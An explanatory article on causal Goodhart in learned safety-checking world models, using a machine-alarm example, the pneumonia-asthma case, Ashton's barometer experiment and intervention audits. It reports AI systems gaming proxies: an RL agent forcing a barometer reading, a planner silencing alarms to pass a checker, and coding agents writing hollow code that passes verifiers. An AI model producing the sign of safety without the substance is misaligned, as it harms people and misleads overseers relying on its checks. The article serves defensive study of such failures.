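# Causal Goodhart in safety checking: when plans act on indicators that a model learned from observation

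## What a checking model learns from records, and what a plan asks of it

Before an AI system carries out a plan, such as a new way to run a chemical plant, its developers can have a second model predict the consequences and block the plan if they look harmful. This *checking model* is a world model, a description of how the world responds to actions. Developers can seldom write such a model by hand for anything complicated, so they train it on records of past events. Those records usually include some measurable variable that was correlated with safe outcomes. The checking model can learn to predict safety from this variable, which is called a *safety indicator*.

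The check can fail when a plan produces the indicator directly. For example, if the records associate a quiet alarm with a healthy machine, the check can approve a harmful plan that silences the alarm, and do so with full confidence. This is a case of *causal Goodhart*, the failure in which acting on a proxy (a measurable stand-in for a goal), or on what links it to the goal, breaks the relation that made the proxy informative. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

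### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI safety around a check of this kind, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification, also mathematical, states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification or, failing that, a bound on the probability that it does not. In one example, about DNA synthesis, the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxic chemicals. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system has to establish for each sequence that the risk stays below a conservative bound. Without a world model, a verifier can only check which outputs follow from which inputs, not whether those outputs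 lead to harm in the outside world.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The calculation doesn't check the model against a real plant or patient, so if the model is wrong, a disaster can occur even when the proof is correct.

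Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how far model error weakens a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then we can be at least (1 − ε)^n confident that a policy proved safe in the model is safe in the real world. With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that floor is about 37 per cent. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of ε. Developers who estimate ε by testing the model on further records get an error rate for cases like those in the records, but a plan that acts to produce the safety indicator creates cases unlike them.

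Under the proposal, a world model has to predict how a given AI output would affect the world, which is a causal question about an intervention. It has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, with conservative overestimates where feasible, in enough detail to express the specification. It should also represent where it applies and how uncertain it is, including uncertainty that can't be given a probability, and people should be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts while the system runs.

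The paper ranks approaches to world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked, and causal models appear at levels 2 and 3. Level 0 has no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data, and level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 uses a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which developers test by checking that it assigns enough credence to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires formally verified abstractions of physical law. Level 5 needs no world model because it requires safety in all possible worlds.

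Goodhart's law also comes up in the discussion of specifications, since a proxy for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when it becomes an optimisation target. The world model can have the same fault, which a better specification will not fix. Even if the specification is exactly right ("nobody gets hurt"), the check will fail if the model forecasts injuries from a sign that the plan itself produces. The formal world model takes an action as an input, but this does not remove the problem. If a developer fits the model to logs in which operators chose their actions for reasons that the logs omit, it will learn what tended to follow those choices, which may be quite different from what would follow if a plan imposed the same action in other circumstances.

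Current world models are very good at learning statistical regularities but often leave out causal dependencies and operational assumptions, according to Zou (2026) in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. For instance, a driving model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how a drop in visibility changes the risk. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review that draws on 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct.

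### Seeing a sign and producing it

Suppose a town clerk records each day whether people on the high street have their umbrellas open and whether anyone slips on the pavement. Hardly anyone slips on days when umbrellas are shut, so shut umbrellas are a safety indicator. An *observational prediction*, written P(harm | indicator), is the probability of harm among recorded cases in which the indicator happened to have a given value. In this example, it is the share of shut-umbrella days on which somebody slipped. An *interventional prediction*, written P(harm | do(indicator)), is the probability of harm if an action sets the indicator to that value, as when the council orders everyone to shut their umbrellas whatever the weather.

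The two numbers differ because rain brings out the umbrellas and also makes the pavement slippery. The clerk never recorded the rain, so it is a *hidden common cause*, or unobserved confounder, which is an unrecorded variable that influences both the indicator (or action) and the outcome.

A *structural causal model* makes the difference exact. In the definition given in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), it consists of the variables to be explained, a set of background variables with a probability distribution, and one function for each explained variable:

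X := f(PA, U)

PA stands for the direct causes of X, its "parents" in the graph, and U for the background influences on it. In the town, rain is determined by the day's weather system, umbrella use by rain and who left their umbrella at home, and falls by rain and the state of people's shoes. Each rule by which a variable's direct causes produce it is a *mechanism*, such as people's habit of opening an umbrella when they feel drops. The assignment sign shows the direction of causation, here from rain to umbrellas, which a correlation does not. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, so the town's graph has one arrow from rain to umbrellas and another from rain to falls.

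The *do-operator* replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Under the council's order, "umbrellas := shut" replaces people's habit, while rain still wets the pavement. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow that points into the variable. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the operation surgery on the model and warns that acting is fundamentally different from conditioning on an observation, despite the similar notation.

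*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives about the simplest example of how the two predictions can differ. A hidden variable U equals 1 with probability p, and both X and Y copy it. Then P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is p. Let U = 1 mean a dry day, X = 1 shut umbrellas and Y = 1 a day without falls. If half of all days are dry, every shut-umbrella day in the records is safe, but only half of all days are safe when the council orders umbrellas shut. The gap is wider in a rainier town. Another century of the clerk's notes would not narrow it, because the notes contain no errors to correct.

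*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) places this distinction within the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Observational prediction belongs to the first level and interventional prediction to the second. The third level covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular person would have stayed upright had the council kept quiet. A checking model needs to make at least interventional predictions. It may also need to evaluate counterfactuals, because an appendix to the guaranteed safe AI paper defines harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under an alternative event.

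Moving from one rung of the causal ladder to the next takes more than data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. An experiment can supply an interventional prediction directly. Records combined with a causal graph can sometimes supply one too, if the effect is identifiable, meaning that the records and the graph together determine it uniquely.

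### Goodhart's law and its causal form

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four kinds, which Garrabrant had introduced in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball:

- Regressional: selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best one, who is shorter.
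- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy may stop tracking the goal, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: intervening on the proxy fails to move the goal, as when someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people play well and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: agents with other goals exploit the proxy, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

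Garrabrant distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other kinds by noting that it occurs when one makes the proxy high, but not when one merely samples a world in which the proxy is high. For example, choosing a used car with a clean repair history works well on average, but erasing a car's history does not repair the car. Although a checking model only chooses among plans, as a buyer chooses among cars, executing the chosen plan is an intervention, and the plan with the best predicted indicator may well be the one that sets the indicator most directly.

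The same distinction limits what we can conclude from formal work on Goodhart's law that studies selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines what happens to the goal among cases where the proxy exceeds a rising threshold. A reassuring result there covers only cases that reached the threshold in the ordinary way, so it implies nothing about cases that somebody pushed over it.

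Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where an intervention can break the relation between a metric and a goal. The first is a *shared cause* of both. Suppose scores on two tests correlate, and a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which helps on both. Both scores may rise, but the skill no longer varies as it did, and any remaining correlation comes from other factors. The outcome need not be worse. If the council roofs over the high street, umbrellas stay shut and people stop slipping on wet pavement. But umbrellas no longer help predict falls, because any remaining falls have causes that umbrellas never tracked. Using them to check the next plan would be uninformative, and Manheim and Garrabrant warn for this reason that further optimisation on the metric can be counterproductive.

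In the second structure, the action changes an *intermediary*, a variable on the path from the goal to the metric. Infection causes fever, and fever raises the thermometer reading. A drug that lowers the fever brings the reading back to normal but may not affect the infection. Once the action sets the intermediary's value, the goal and the metric are independent. This case is difficult for a safety check because the thermometer reading is accurate even if the infection remains.

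The third structure is *metric manipulation*, in which the action sets the metric and changes nothing else. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades. The grades then carry less information about learning, or none if the teacher changes all of them. This is true however the metric and the goal were connected beforehand.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart, unlike the regressional and extremal kinds, can occur without uncertainty or a mistaken understanding of the original relation. A planner may have an accurate model of wind speeds across a plain and still go wrong, because building enough windmills there changes the wind. Mistakes about causes can also bring the failure on, as can lack of foresight. A checking model's P(harm | indicator) may be exactly correct and hold up on every new batch of records, but the check will still fail if it uses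 that number to answer a question about P(harm | do(indicator)).

A proxy does not necessarily fail under pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) infers that a proxy needs validation under the interventions it will guide, and that the effects depend on the measure, the choices available and the environment. Setting an indicator can work when it causes the safe outcome. For example, spreading grit on an icy pavement prevents falls regardless of who orders it.

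Garrabrant wrote in his post that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, and that AI systems in the relevant kind of environment would easily avoid the error. Later papers do give examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that longer answers tend to be better because informativeness makes answers both longer and better. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, may then learn to favour length, and optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this should look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments. By Garrabrant's test, it matters how the answers become long. Picking the longest of several answers from an unchanged language model would still tend to pick informative ones, but training the model to write at length can change what determines length. In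 a coding example from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), an agent told to add unit tests writes tests that pass, without the development effort that made tests a symptom of good code.

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy problem to test whether standard algorithms make the mistake. A dog wants to walk without its coat if the sun will shine. Air pressure, which the dog cannot see, is high half the time. It determines both the next period's weather and the reading on a barometer, each with 90 per cent reliability. The barometer has a button that sets the reading to high. After a high reading without a button press, the chance of rain is 18 per cent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). After a button press, it is 50 per cent, because the reading no longer depends on the pressure.

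Ashton trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, which learn by trial and error from rewards, ten times each. A2C learned every time to wait for a genuine high reading, and earned an average of 4.15. DQN learned every time to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and earned an average of 2.05. When Ashton made the pressure visible, DQN found the best strategy in all ten runs.

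The causal model predicts this low score. A coatless walk gains 8 in sun and loses 8 in rain, so it is worth 5.12 on average after a genuine high reading and 0 after a forced one. Half the time the dog finds a genuine high reading. The other half, it loses 1 for the press and gains nothing on average from the walk, so its overall average is 2.06.

This result comes from one small environment with default settings, and it does not show that DQN fails in general or that A2C is safe. DQN's failure here is surprising because it had pressed the button many times in training and had encountered the resulting rain. Ashton hypothesizes that the algorithm's memory of past experience did not keep the preceding action, so genuine high readings were not distinguished from forced ones.

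## Deciding whether a plan breaks the learned relation

In Ashton's toy problem, the dog got wet because a learning algorithm treated a forced barometer reading like a genuine one. A checking model can similarly treat an alarm that the plan silenced like one that stayed quiet on its own. If the model also applies a safety limit, it may approve a harmful plan and even prefer it to a good one. Whether this happens depends on why the indicator was correlated with safety in the records and on what the plan changes.

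### The machine-alarm example

Consider an invented plant with 2,000 machines, half of them well maintained. Each machine has an alarm that responds to signs of wear. The alarm is quiet on 90 per cent of the well-maintained machines and on 20 per cent of the rest. Over the next month, harm (an injury to the operator, say) strikes 1 per cent of the well-maintained machines, whether or not the alarm sounds. On poorly maintained machines it strikes 20 per cent if the alarm is quiet but only 10 per cent if it sounds, because a sounding alarm prompts repairs. The month then looks like this:

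| Maintenance | Alarm | Machines | Cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Quiet | 900 | 9 |
| Good | Sounding | 100 | 1 |
| Poor | Quiet | 200 | 40 |
| Poor | Sounding | 800 | 80 |

The plant's log records the alarm and the harm, but not the maintenance. Harm occurred at 49 of the 1,100 machines with quiet alarms, so P(harm | quiet) is 4.5 per cent. It occurred at 81 of the 900 with sounding alarms, so P(harm | sounding) is 9 per cent. A checking model trained on the log will learn these two numbers, and they are correct for predicting which machines will cause harm under present arrangements.

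Suppose a plan silences every alarm. Silencing an alarm repairs nothing, so the plant still has 1,000 machines in each condition. Harm occurs in 10 of the well-maintained machines and 200 of the others, because no alarm prompts a repair. That is 210 of 2,000 machines, so P(harm | do(quiet)) is 10.5 per cent. If a plan instead makes every alarm sound, harm occurs in 10 of the well-maintained machines and 100 of the others, so P(harm | do(sounding)) is 5.5 per cent.

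The two predictions for a quiet alarm differ only in the share of well-maintained machines:

P(harm | quiet) = 9/11 × 1% + 2/11 × 20% = 4.5%

P(harm | do(quiet)) = 1/2 × 1% + 1/2 × 20% = 10.5%

In the log, 9 out of 11 quiet alarms belong to well-maintained machines. After the plan is carried out, only half do. The second calculation assumes that a poorly maintained machine is equally dangerous whether its alarm stays quiet by itself or somebody silences it. We stipulate that here, but in a real plant someone would have to check it.

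Suppose the checking model passes any plan with a predicted harm of at most 5 per cent. The alarm is its only input, so it predicts a plan's harm from the share of alarms that will be quiet. If the plant maintains every machine, 90 per cent of alarms will be quiet, and the predicted harm is 0.9 × 4.5% + 0.1 × 9%, or 4.95 per cent.

| Plan | Predicted harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 6.5% | 6.5% |
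| Silence every alarm | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Maintain every machine | 4.9% | 1% |
| Make every alarm sound | 9% | 5.5% |

The checker passes the plan to silence the alarms and ranks it as safer than the plan to maintain the machines, although silencing the alarms causes more than ten times as much harm. No plan can rank above silencing them, because no prediction can fall below the 4.5 per cent for quiet alarms. The checker also rates making every alarm sound as worse than doing nothing, although sounding them all would reduce harm.

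The 10.5 per cent figure averages over all the machines, including those whose alarms were already quiet. The plan does more damage among the 900 machines whose alarms were sounding. The checker predicts that cases of harm among them will fall from 81 to 40, but they rise to 161, or 17.9 per cent, because 800 of these machines are poorly maintained and have now lost their repairs.

### How the indicator came to go with safety

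A reviewer can check whether a plan breaks the learned relation by drawing the causal graph and deleting the arrows into every variable that the plan sets. The reviewer then looks at which paths still connect the indicator with harm.

The simplest case is an indicator that itself prevents harm. Suppose machine guards keep operators' hands away from moving parts, and machines with guards have fewer injuries in the log. A plan to fit more guards doesn't change the effect of guards on injuries, so the learned relation still holds. But it holds in full only if the guards account for the whole difference in injuries. If careful managers fit guards and also train their staff, some of the difference comes from the training, and a plan that only fits guards will prevent fewer injuries than one would expect from the log.

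Even a real cause may have a different effect at values outside the records. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. A model may learn the relation near the ground perfectly and still be wrong about wind higher up. This is extremal rather than causal Goodhart, and a correct causal graph does not prevent it.

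An indicator can also be a symptom of safety, in which case its usefulness depends on how the plan changes it. A machine in good order vibrates little, so its vibration sensor gives a low reading. Padding the sensor also lowers the reading but doesn't change the machine. If a plan pads every sensor, the low readings carry no information, and P(harm | do(low reading)) is the overall rate of harm, P(harm). If a plan repairs the machines instead, the sensors still respond to the machines' condition, so the learned relation still holds.

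An accident can't affect readings taken before it happens, so a reading that seems to be a symptom of future harm is a symptom of some present condition, such as a worn bearing, that will also cause the harm. Many apparent symptoms of safety therefore share a cause with safety.

Maintenance both keeps the alarm quiet and prevents harm, so the alarm and safety share a cause. Silencing the alarm cuts the arrow from maintenance to the alarm, so a quiet alarm no longer implies good maintenance. A plan that improves maintenance moves the alarm and the harm in the direction the log suggests, but the predicted size of the effect can still be badly wrong, as with the prediction of 4.9 per cent when the true figure was 1 per cent. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that learning from data without accounting for the data's causal structure makes the proxy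 diverge from the goal. They distinguish three structures: an ordinary confounding factor, a new structure they call mirror confounding, and a cascade.

If an intermediary links the indicator to the outcome, a plan can break the relation by changing the intermediary. In the plant, a sounding alarm prevents harm only because technicians respond to it. Suppose a plan makes every alarm sound but saves money by dismissing the technicians. Harm on the poorly maintained machines then returns to 20 per cent, and overall harm is 10.5 per cent instead of 5.5. A checker that had correctly learned the effect of alarms, even from experiments, would miss this increase if it had no variable for repairs.

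Finally, the relation may come from how the plant selects its records. Suppose that when a machine causes harm while its alarm is quiet, the plant scraps it along with its log. The surviving records then cover 1,051 machines with quiet alarms, none of which caused harm. This relation is false even for machines that nobody interferes with, so a complete count the following month would expose it. Such a count would not expose the error in the other structures, where the observational prediction is right and only its use for the plan is wrong.

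Real indicators often combine several causal structures. Good maintenance both keeps the alarm quiet and prevents harm, so quiet alarms go with less harm in the log. But a sounding alarm also prompts repairs that prevent harm, so keeping it quiet causes more harm. Finding one arrow from the indicator to the outcome therefore does not show that the relation is safe to act on. *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness* treats Goodhart failures as mistaken inferences about the causal diagram and classifies them by which aspect of the diagram the agent got wrong, of which the arrows are only one.

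### The pneumonia model

A case from medicine shows how a model can learn a true relation that would be dangerous to act on. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the episode. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor.

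The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

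The asthma example fits the intermediary structure, with a chain from asthma to intensive care to survival. (In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the chain runs from the goal to the metric, but the relation breaks in the same way.) A hospital can't set the indicator, because it can't give patients asthma or take it away, but it can set the care. If it used the model to decide on admissions, it would send asthmatic patients home and so remove the care that kept their death rate low. The hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)), but the model estimates P(death | asthma) from patients who mostly received aggressive treatment.

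The data also lacked the intermediary, intensive care. The 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues reanalysed cover patients' histories, physical examinations, laboratory results and chest X-rays, but not treatment. Adding a variable for intensive care might not have been enough, because people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner (Caruana, 2017), which creates a second path from asthma to survival.

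The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma as a feature, but could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC of 0.857 was the best of the five methods they compared, and it too had learned to associate asthma with lower risk. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the asthma pattern improved the model's score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and the researchers suspected that earlier or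 more aggressive care was again the reason.

In a close parallel to the quiet alarm, the same model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with no blood urea nitrogen measurement, probably because doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look healthy. The patient's apparent health causes both the missing test and the good outcome. A hospital could therefore lower its predicted death rate by no longer ordering the test, without helping any patients.

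Because the model was readable, an expert could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Either change removes a known error but does not show how asthmatic patients would fare at home, and doctors could not ethically withhold treatment to find out. The correction depends on medical knowledge that was not in the records.

### Choosing cases and changing them

Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*) says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many of its asthmatic customers will die given the care they will receive. It can estimate this from the records, provided that its decisions do not change that care.

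The same contrast holds in the plant. If an inspector picks a machine with a quiet alarm for a demonstration, the chance of harm really is 4.5 per cent, because picking a machine does not change its maintenance. If the inspector instead picks one with a sounding alarm and silences it, the chance is 17.9 per cent, even though its alarm is also quiet on the day of the demonstration.

Selecting on a metric can also go wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a regulator who mistakes a shared cause of the metric and the goal for a direct link between them. If the regulator only selects on the metric, this mistake can make regressional or extremal errors worse, but it does not produce causal ones. If the shared cause is fixed, selecting on the metric achieves nothing. In the plant, for example, once every machine is well maintained, choosing those with quiet alarms no longer reduces harm.

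*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared selecting a language model's answers with changing the model itself. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers from an unchanged language model, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model. With both methods, the 6-billion-parameter model's score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Avoiding interventions therefore removes causal Goodhart but not every Goodhart effect.

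The paper attributes most of that fall to extremal Goodhart. Its example of causal Goodhart supposes, without measuring it, that informativeness makes answers both longer and better. The paper also uses answer length to illustrate extremal Goodhart, since longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length. The researchers had noticed models producing very long answers where short ones would be preferable, but this fits either explanation. To tell them apart, one could lengthen short answers without adding information. The answers should get better if length itself improves quality within the normal range, but not if informativeness causes both length and quality.

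### When records are enough

A checking model that trains only on records can still predict a plan's effect correctly. It is enough that the records contain the action and everything in the starting state that matters for the outcome, that nothing hidden influences both the choice of action and the outcome, and that the records cover the action in states like the one where the plan will use it. Then:

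P(harm | state, action) = P(harm | state, do(action))

Suppose the plant's log recorded how well each machine was maintained and every time somebody silenced an alarm, with enough cases for both well-maintained machines and the others. It would show that harm followed 1 per cent of silencings on well-maintained machines and 20 per cent on the others. Since the plant has equal numbers of both, the checker would correctly predict a 10.5 per cent chance of harm from the plan and reject it.

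Recording only the action would not be enough. Technicians might silence only alarms they know to be false, on machines they know to be in good order. If the log omits maintenance, it will show harm following silencing only 1 per cent of the time, and the checker will rate the plan even more favourably than before. Adding maintenance to the log removes this confounding, but the log will still have no cases of silencing on a poorly maintained machine, so any prediction for those machines would be extrapolation.

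Ashton's experiments allow a small test of these conditions, because the two algorithms faced the same problem with the air pressure hidden and with it visible. DQN learned to press the button when the pressure was hidden but not when it was visible, and A2C did not learn to press it in either case. With the pressure visible, A2C settled on a lower-reward strategy in three of its ten runs, but this was not the causal error. In those runs, the dog used the barometer to decide whether to wear its coat instead of waiting for high pressure.

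In a second experiment, Ashton gave the pressure a 75 per cent chance of staying the same from one period to the next. With the pressure hidden, A2C again found the best strategy in all ten runs and earned an average of 3.58. DQN kept its original button strategy in eight runs. In the other two, it learned to press the button unless the barometer and the weather outside were both favourable. DQN's average fell to 0.87, from 2.05 in the first experiment. When Ashton made the pressure visible, both algorithms stopped using the button and averaged about 4.6.

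DQN's loss is larger because the dog usually presses the button after a low reading, when the pressure is probably low and likely to stay low. Given the probabilities in the problem, rain then follows a forced high reading 66 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent in the first experiment. The 900 sounding alarms in the plant are similar. Planners have most reason to force an indicator when it is unfavourable, so the cases they change are often worse than average.

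Ashton suggests a second reason for DQN's failure besides the gap in its memory, although the experiments isolate neither. DQN updates its estimates from experience gathered under earlier strategies, whereas A2C learns only from its current strategy. If that strategy never presses the button, all the high readings are genuine, so A2C does not need a record of past actions to interpret them. If this explanation is right, A2C's success would depend on how it gathers data, and a checking model that trains on other people's logs lacks that advantage.

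Ashton acknowledges that adding past actions to the algorithm's input might solve the barometer problem. But in real applications, hidden variables can keep having effects for a very long time, and no fixed length of history is certain to be enough.

### Why planners find the cheap plan

A planner can choose to silence the alarms without any intent to deceive. Suppose also that silencing an alarm costs £1 and maintaining a machine costs £100. The planner looks for the cheapest plan that the checker will pass. The predicted harm depends only on the share of quiet alarms, so a plan meets the 5 per cent limit exactly when at least 88 per cent of the alarms, or 1,760, are quiet. In the log, 1,100 are already quiet, so the planner needs 660 more.

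The planner can get 660 more quiet alarms by silencing 660 that are sounding, for £660, or by maintaining more machines. Maintaining a neglected machine raises the chance that its alarm will be quiet from 20 per cent to 90 per cent, so the planner would have to maintain about 943 machines, for £94,300. Both plans have a predicted harm of 5 per cent, but the true harm is 9.4 per cent if the planner silences alarms chosen at random from those sounding, and 1.3 per cent if it maintains the machines. An ordinary search for the lowest cost will pick the cheaper plan, even if the planner has no information about the checker's weakness.

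This result depends on the prices. If silencing an alarm cost more than about £143, for instance because the alarm was in a locked cabinet, maintenance would be the cheaper way to pass the check. But signs are often easier to change than their causes. Maintenance takes parts, labour and time, while flipping a switch or editing a line in a database may be enough to change a sign. A lock also doesn't correct the checker's prediction, so the same error will recur if a planner finds a cheaper way to silence the alarm.

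Manheim and Garrabrant describe how such routes can escape notice in their model of the "cobra effect", where a regulator rewards an agent for a metric and the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or that had always been constant. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In the plant, the constant cause is the silencing switch. If nobody used it while the log was running, the log contains no evidence of its effect. A planner that tries many combinations of actions will eventually include the switch.

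A learned world model can have the same weakness. Ashton cites Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) as a possible example of causal Goodhart. Their AI system trained inside its own learned model of the computer game *Doom* and sometimes found strategies that succeeded in the model but failed in the actual game. A checker that relied on that model would have approved those strategies.

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, for which passing an automatic test is the usual sign of correct code. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes the general problem as a task description that leaves out some of what the user wants, so that the easiest plan that satisfies it literally is one the user would have refused. The paper studies Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of agents' attempts at command-line tasks. In 2,243 of these attempts, labeled "hollow implementations" in the dataset, the agent's work passed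 the task's verifier without properly solving the task.

The prompts used to obtain the hacks included added text that encouraged the agents to look for them, so the number does not measure how often coding agents do this in ordinary use. It does show that agents can repeatedly produce the sign of correct code without the correct code when encouraged to.

The paper classifies hollow implementations as extremal Goodhart because they satisfy the verifier "to the point of pathology", but they seem closer to causal Goodhart. A hollow program gets the same pass as a correct one, so its result is not an extreme value. In ordinary development, code passes because it is correct, but a hollow program passes without being correct. The classification matters for the remedy, because keeping an agent within the normal range of test results would not exclude a hollow program. A checker would have to represent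 what the code does separately from whether it passes.

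## Testing a checking model by intervening

Developers usually test a learned model on records held out from training. This test would not find the fault in the plant's checking model, which judges machines only by their alarms. If the plant runs as before, the next month's log will again show harm at about 4.5 per cent of machines with quiet alarms and 9 per cent of those with sounding alarms, as the model predicts. The correlation recurs because differences in maintenance produce it in both months.

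More records would not help either. Imagine a second plant where maintenance has no effect on harm, but the noise of an alarm distracts the operators and raises the chance of harm from 4.5 to 9 per cent. If its alarms are quiet as often as the first plant's, the two logs will look alike, and any model will get the same score on both. Yet silencing every alarm would lower the chance of harm to 4.5 per cent in the second plant and raise it to 10.5 per cent in the first. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about AI systems that learn how to act from stored records, by constructing two worlds that produce identical records but have different best actions.

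Prediction error can also stay level while a model's representation of causes gets worse. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, simulated six objects in a ring, where a push on one object travels to the next. They spaced out the observations until the push went through four stages of movement between one observation and the next. The model's score for finding the direct links between objects fell from 0.999 to 0.337, where 1 is perfect, but its prediction error hardly changed. Coarse timing caused this failure, not confounding, but an accuracy test would still have missed it.

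### The order of the test

To find the error, reviewers have to try the kind of action that the plan contains. In a *matched intervention*, they apply the same action from the same starting state in the model and in the environment, then compare the effects. Vakalis (2026) audits world models this way in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, but interprets the comparison only if two earlier checks, called gates, have passed. Reviewers of a checking model could follow the same order after some preparation.

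Testers would first list the indicators that a plan can change. For each of the checking model's inputs, they would ask what could change it other than a real change in safety. A switch, a database edit and padding on a sensor all count, even if nobody used them while the log was being recorded.

For each indicator on the list, reviewers then choose one action that sets it directly and, for contrast, another that changes it through its usual cause. They should keep some of these interventions out of the training data. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes scoring world models on held-out interventions. It predicts that models that do not represent objects separately will perform adequately on the kinds of action in their training data but much worse when an intervention involves a new object.

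The starting states have to match closely. In an early version of one simulated test, Resani and Shi restored the objects' positions but not the simulator's record of their contacts, and runs that should have been identical came out different. The choice of cases matters too. For another benchmark, they first collected the cases where the action moved a block separately from those where it did not. A classifier given only the set-up of each case could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.834. They rebuilt the benchmark to bring the AUC down to 0.50 (chance) and based no claims on the first version. Outside a simulator, nobody can run a machine twice from the same moment, so reviewers would have to assign the action at random across many machines and compare averages.

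The first gate, *capture*, checks that the model represents the quantity of interest. Many world models turn camera images into a *latent state*, a list of numbers without labels. Vakalis trains a simple statistical readout to estimate the quantity, such as a robot's speed, from the latent states of real situations, then tests it on new situations. If the readout fails, a wrong prediction later might only mean that the latent state never contained the information. The result can also depend on which part of the model the readout uses. In the world model DreamerV3, Vakalis could recover the quantity from the probability distribution over latent states, but not from a single state sampled from it.

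The second gate checks that the readout can detect the action's real effect. Vakalis carries out the action in the environment, which in these experiments is a physics simulator, encodes the real end state with the model, and applies the same readout. If the readout can't detect the effect in the real end state, its reading of an imagined one can't be used to judge the model's predictions.

Vakalis compares the predicted effect with the real one only after the model passes both gates, and uses two baselines. The first assumes the action has no effect, so a model that does worse than this is misleading about the action. The second applies the readout to the real end state, which shows how much of the error comes from the readout. If the imagined end state gives a clearly larger error than the real one, the model has predicted the action's consequences wrongly. A model that fails either gate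 has not passed the audit, because its predictions about actions remain untested.

Reviewers of a safety check should also compare the verdicts based on the model's estimates with those based on the effects measured by intervening. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) points out that a decision usually depends on whether an effect is above or below a threshold, so a biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. Average error can also mislead when few actions have an effect. In one of Resani and Shi's test sets, only 6.5 per cent of the actions noticeably moved the block, so the average mostly reflected cases where it barely moved, if at all. Reviewers should therefore score the actions that do have an effect separately.

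### What the audit found

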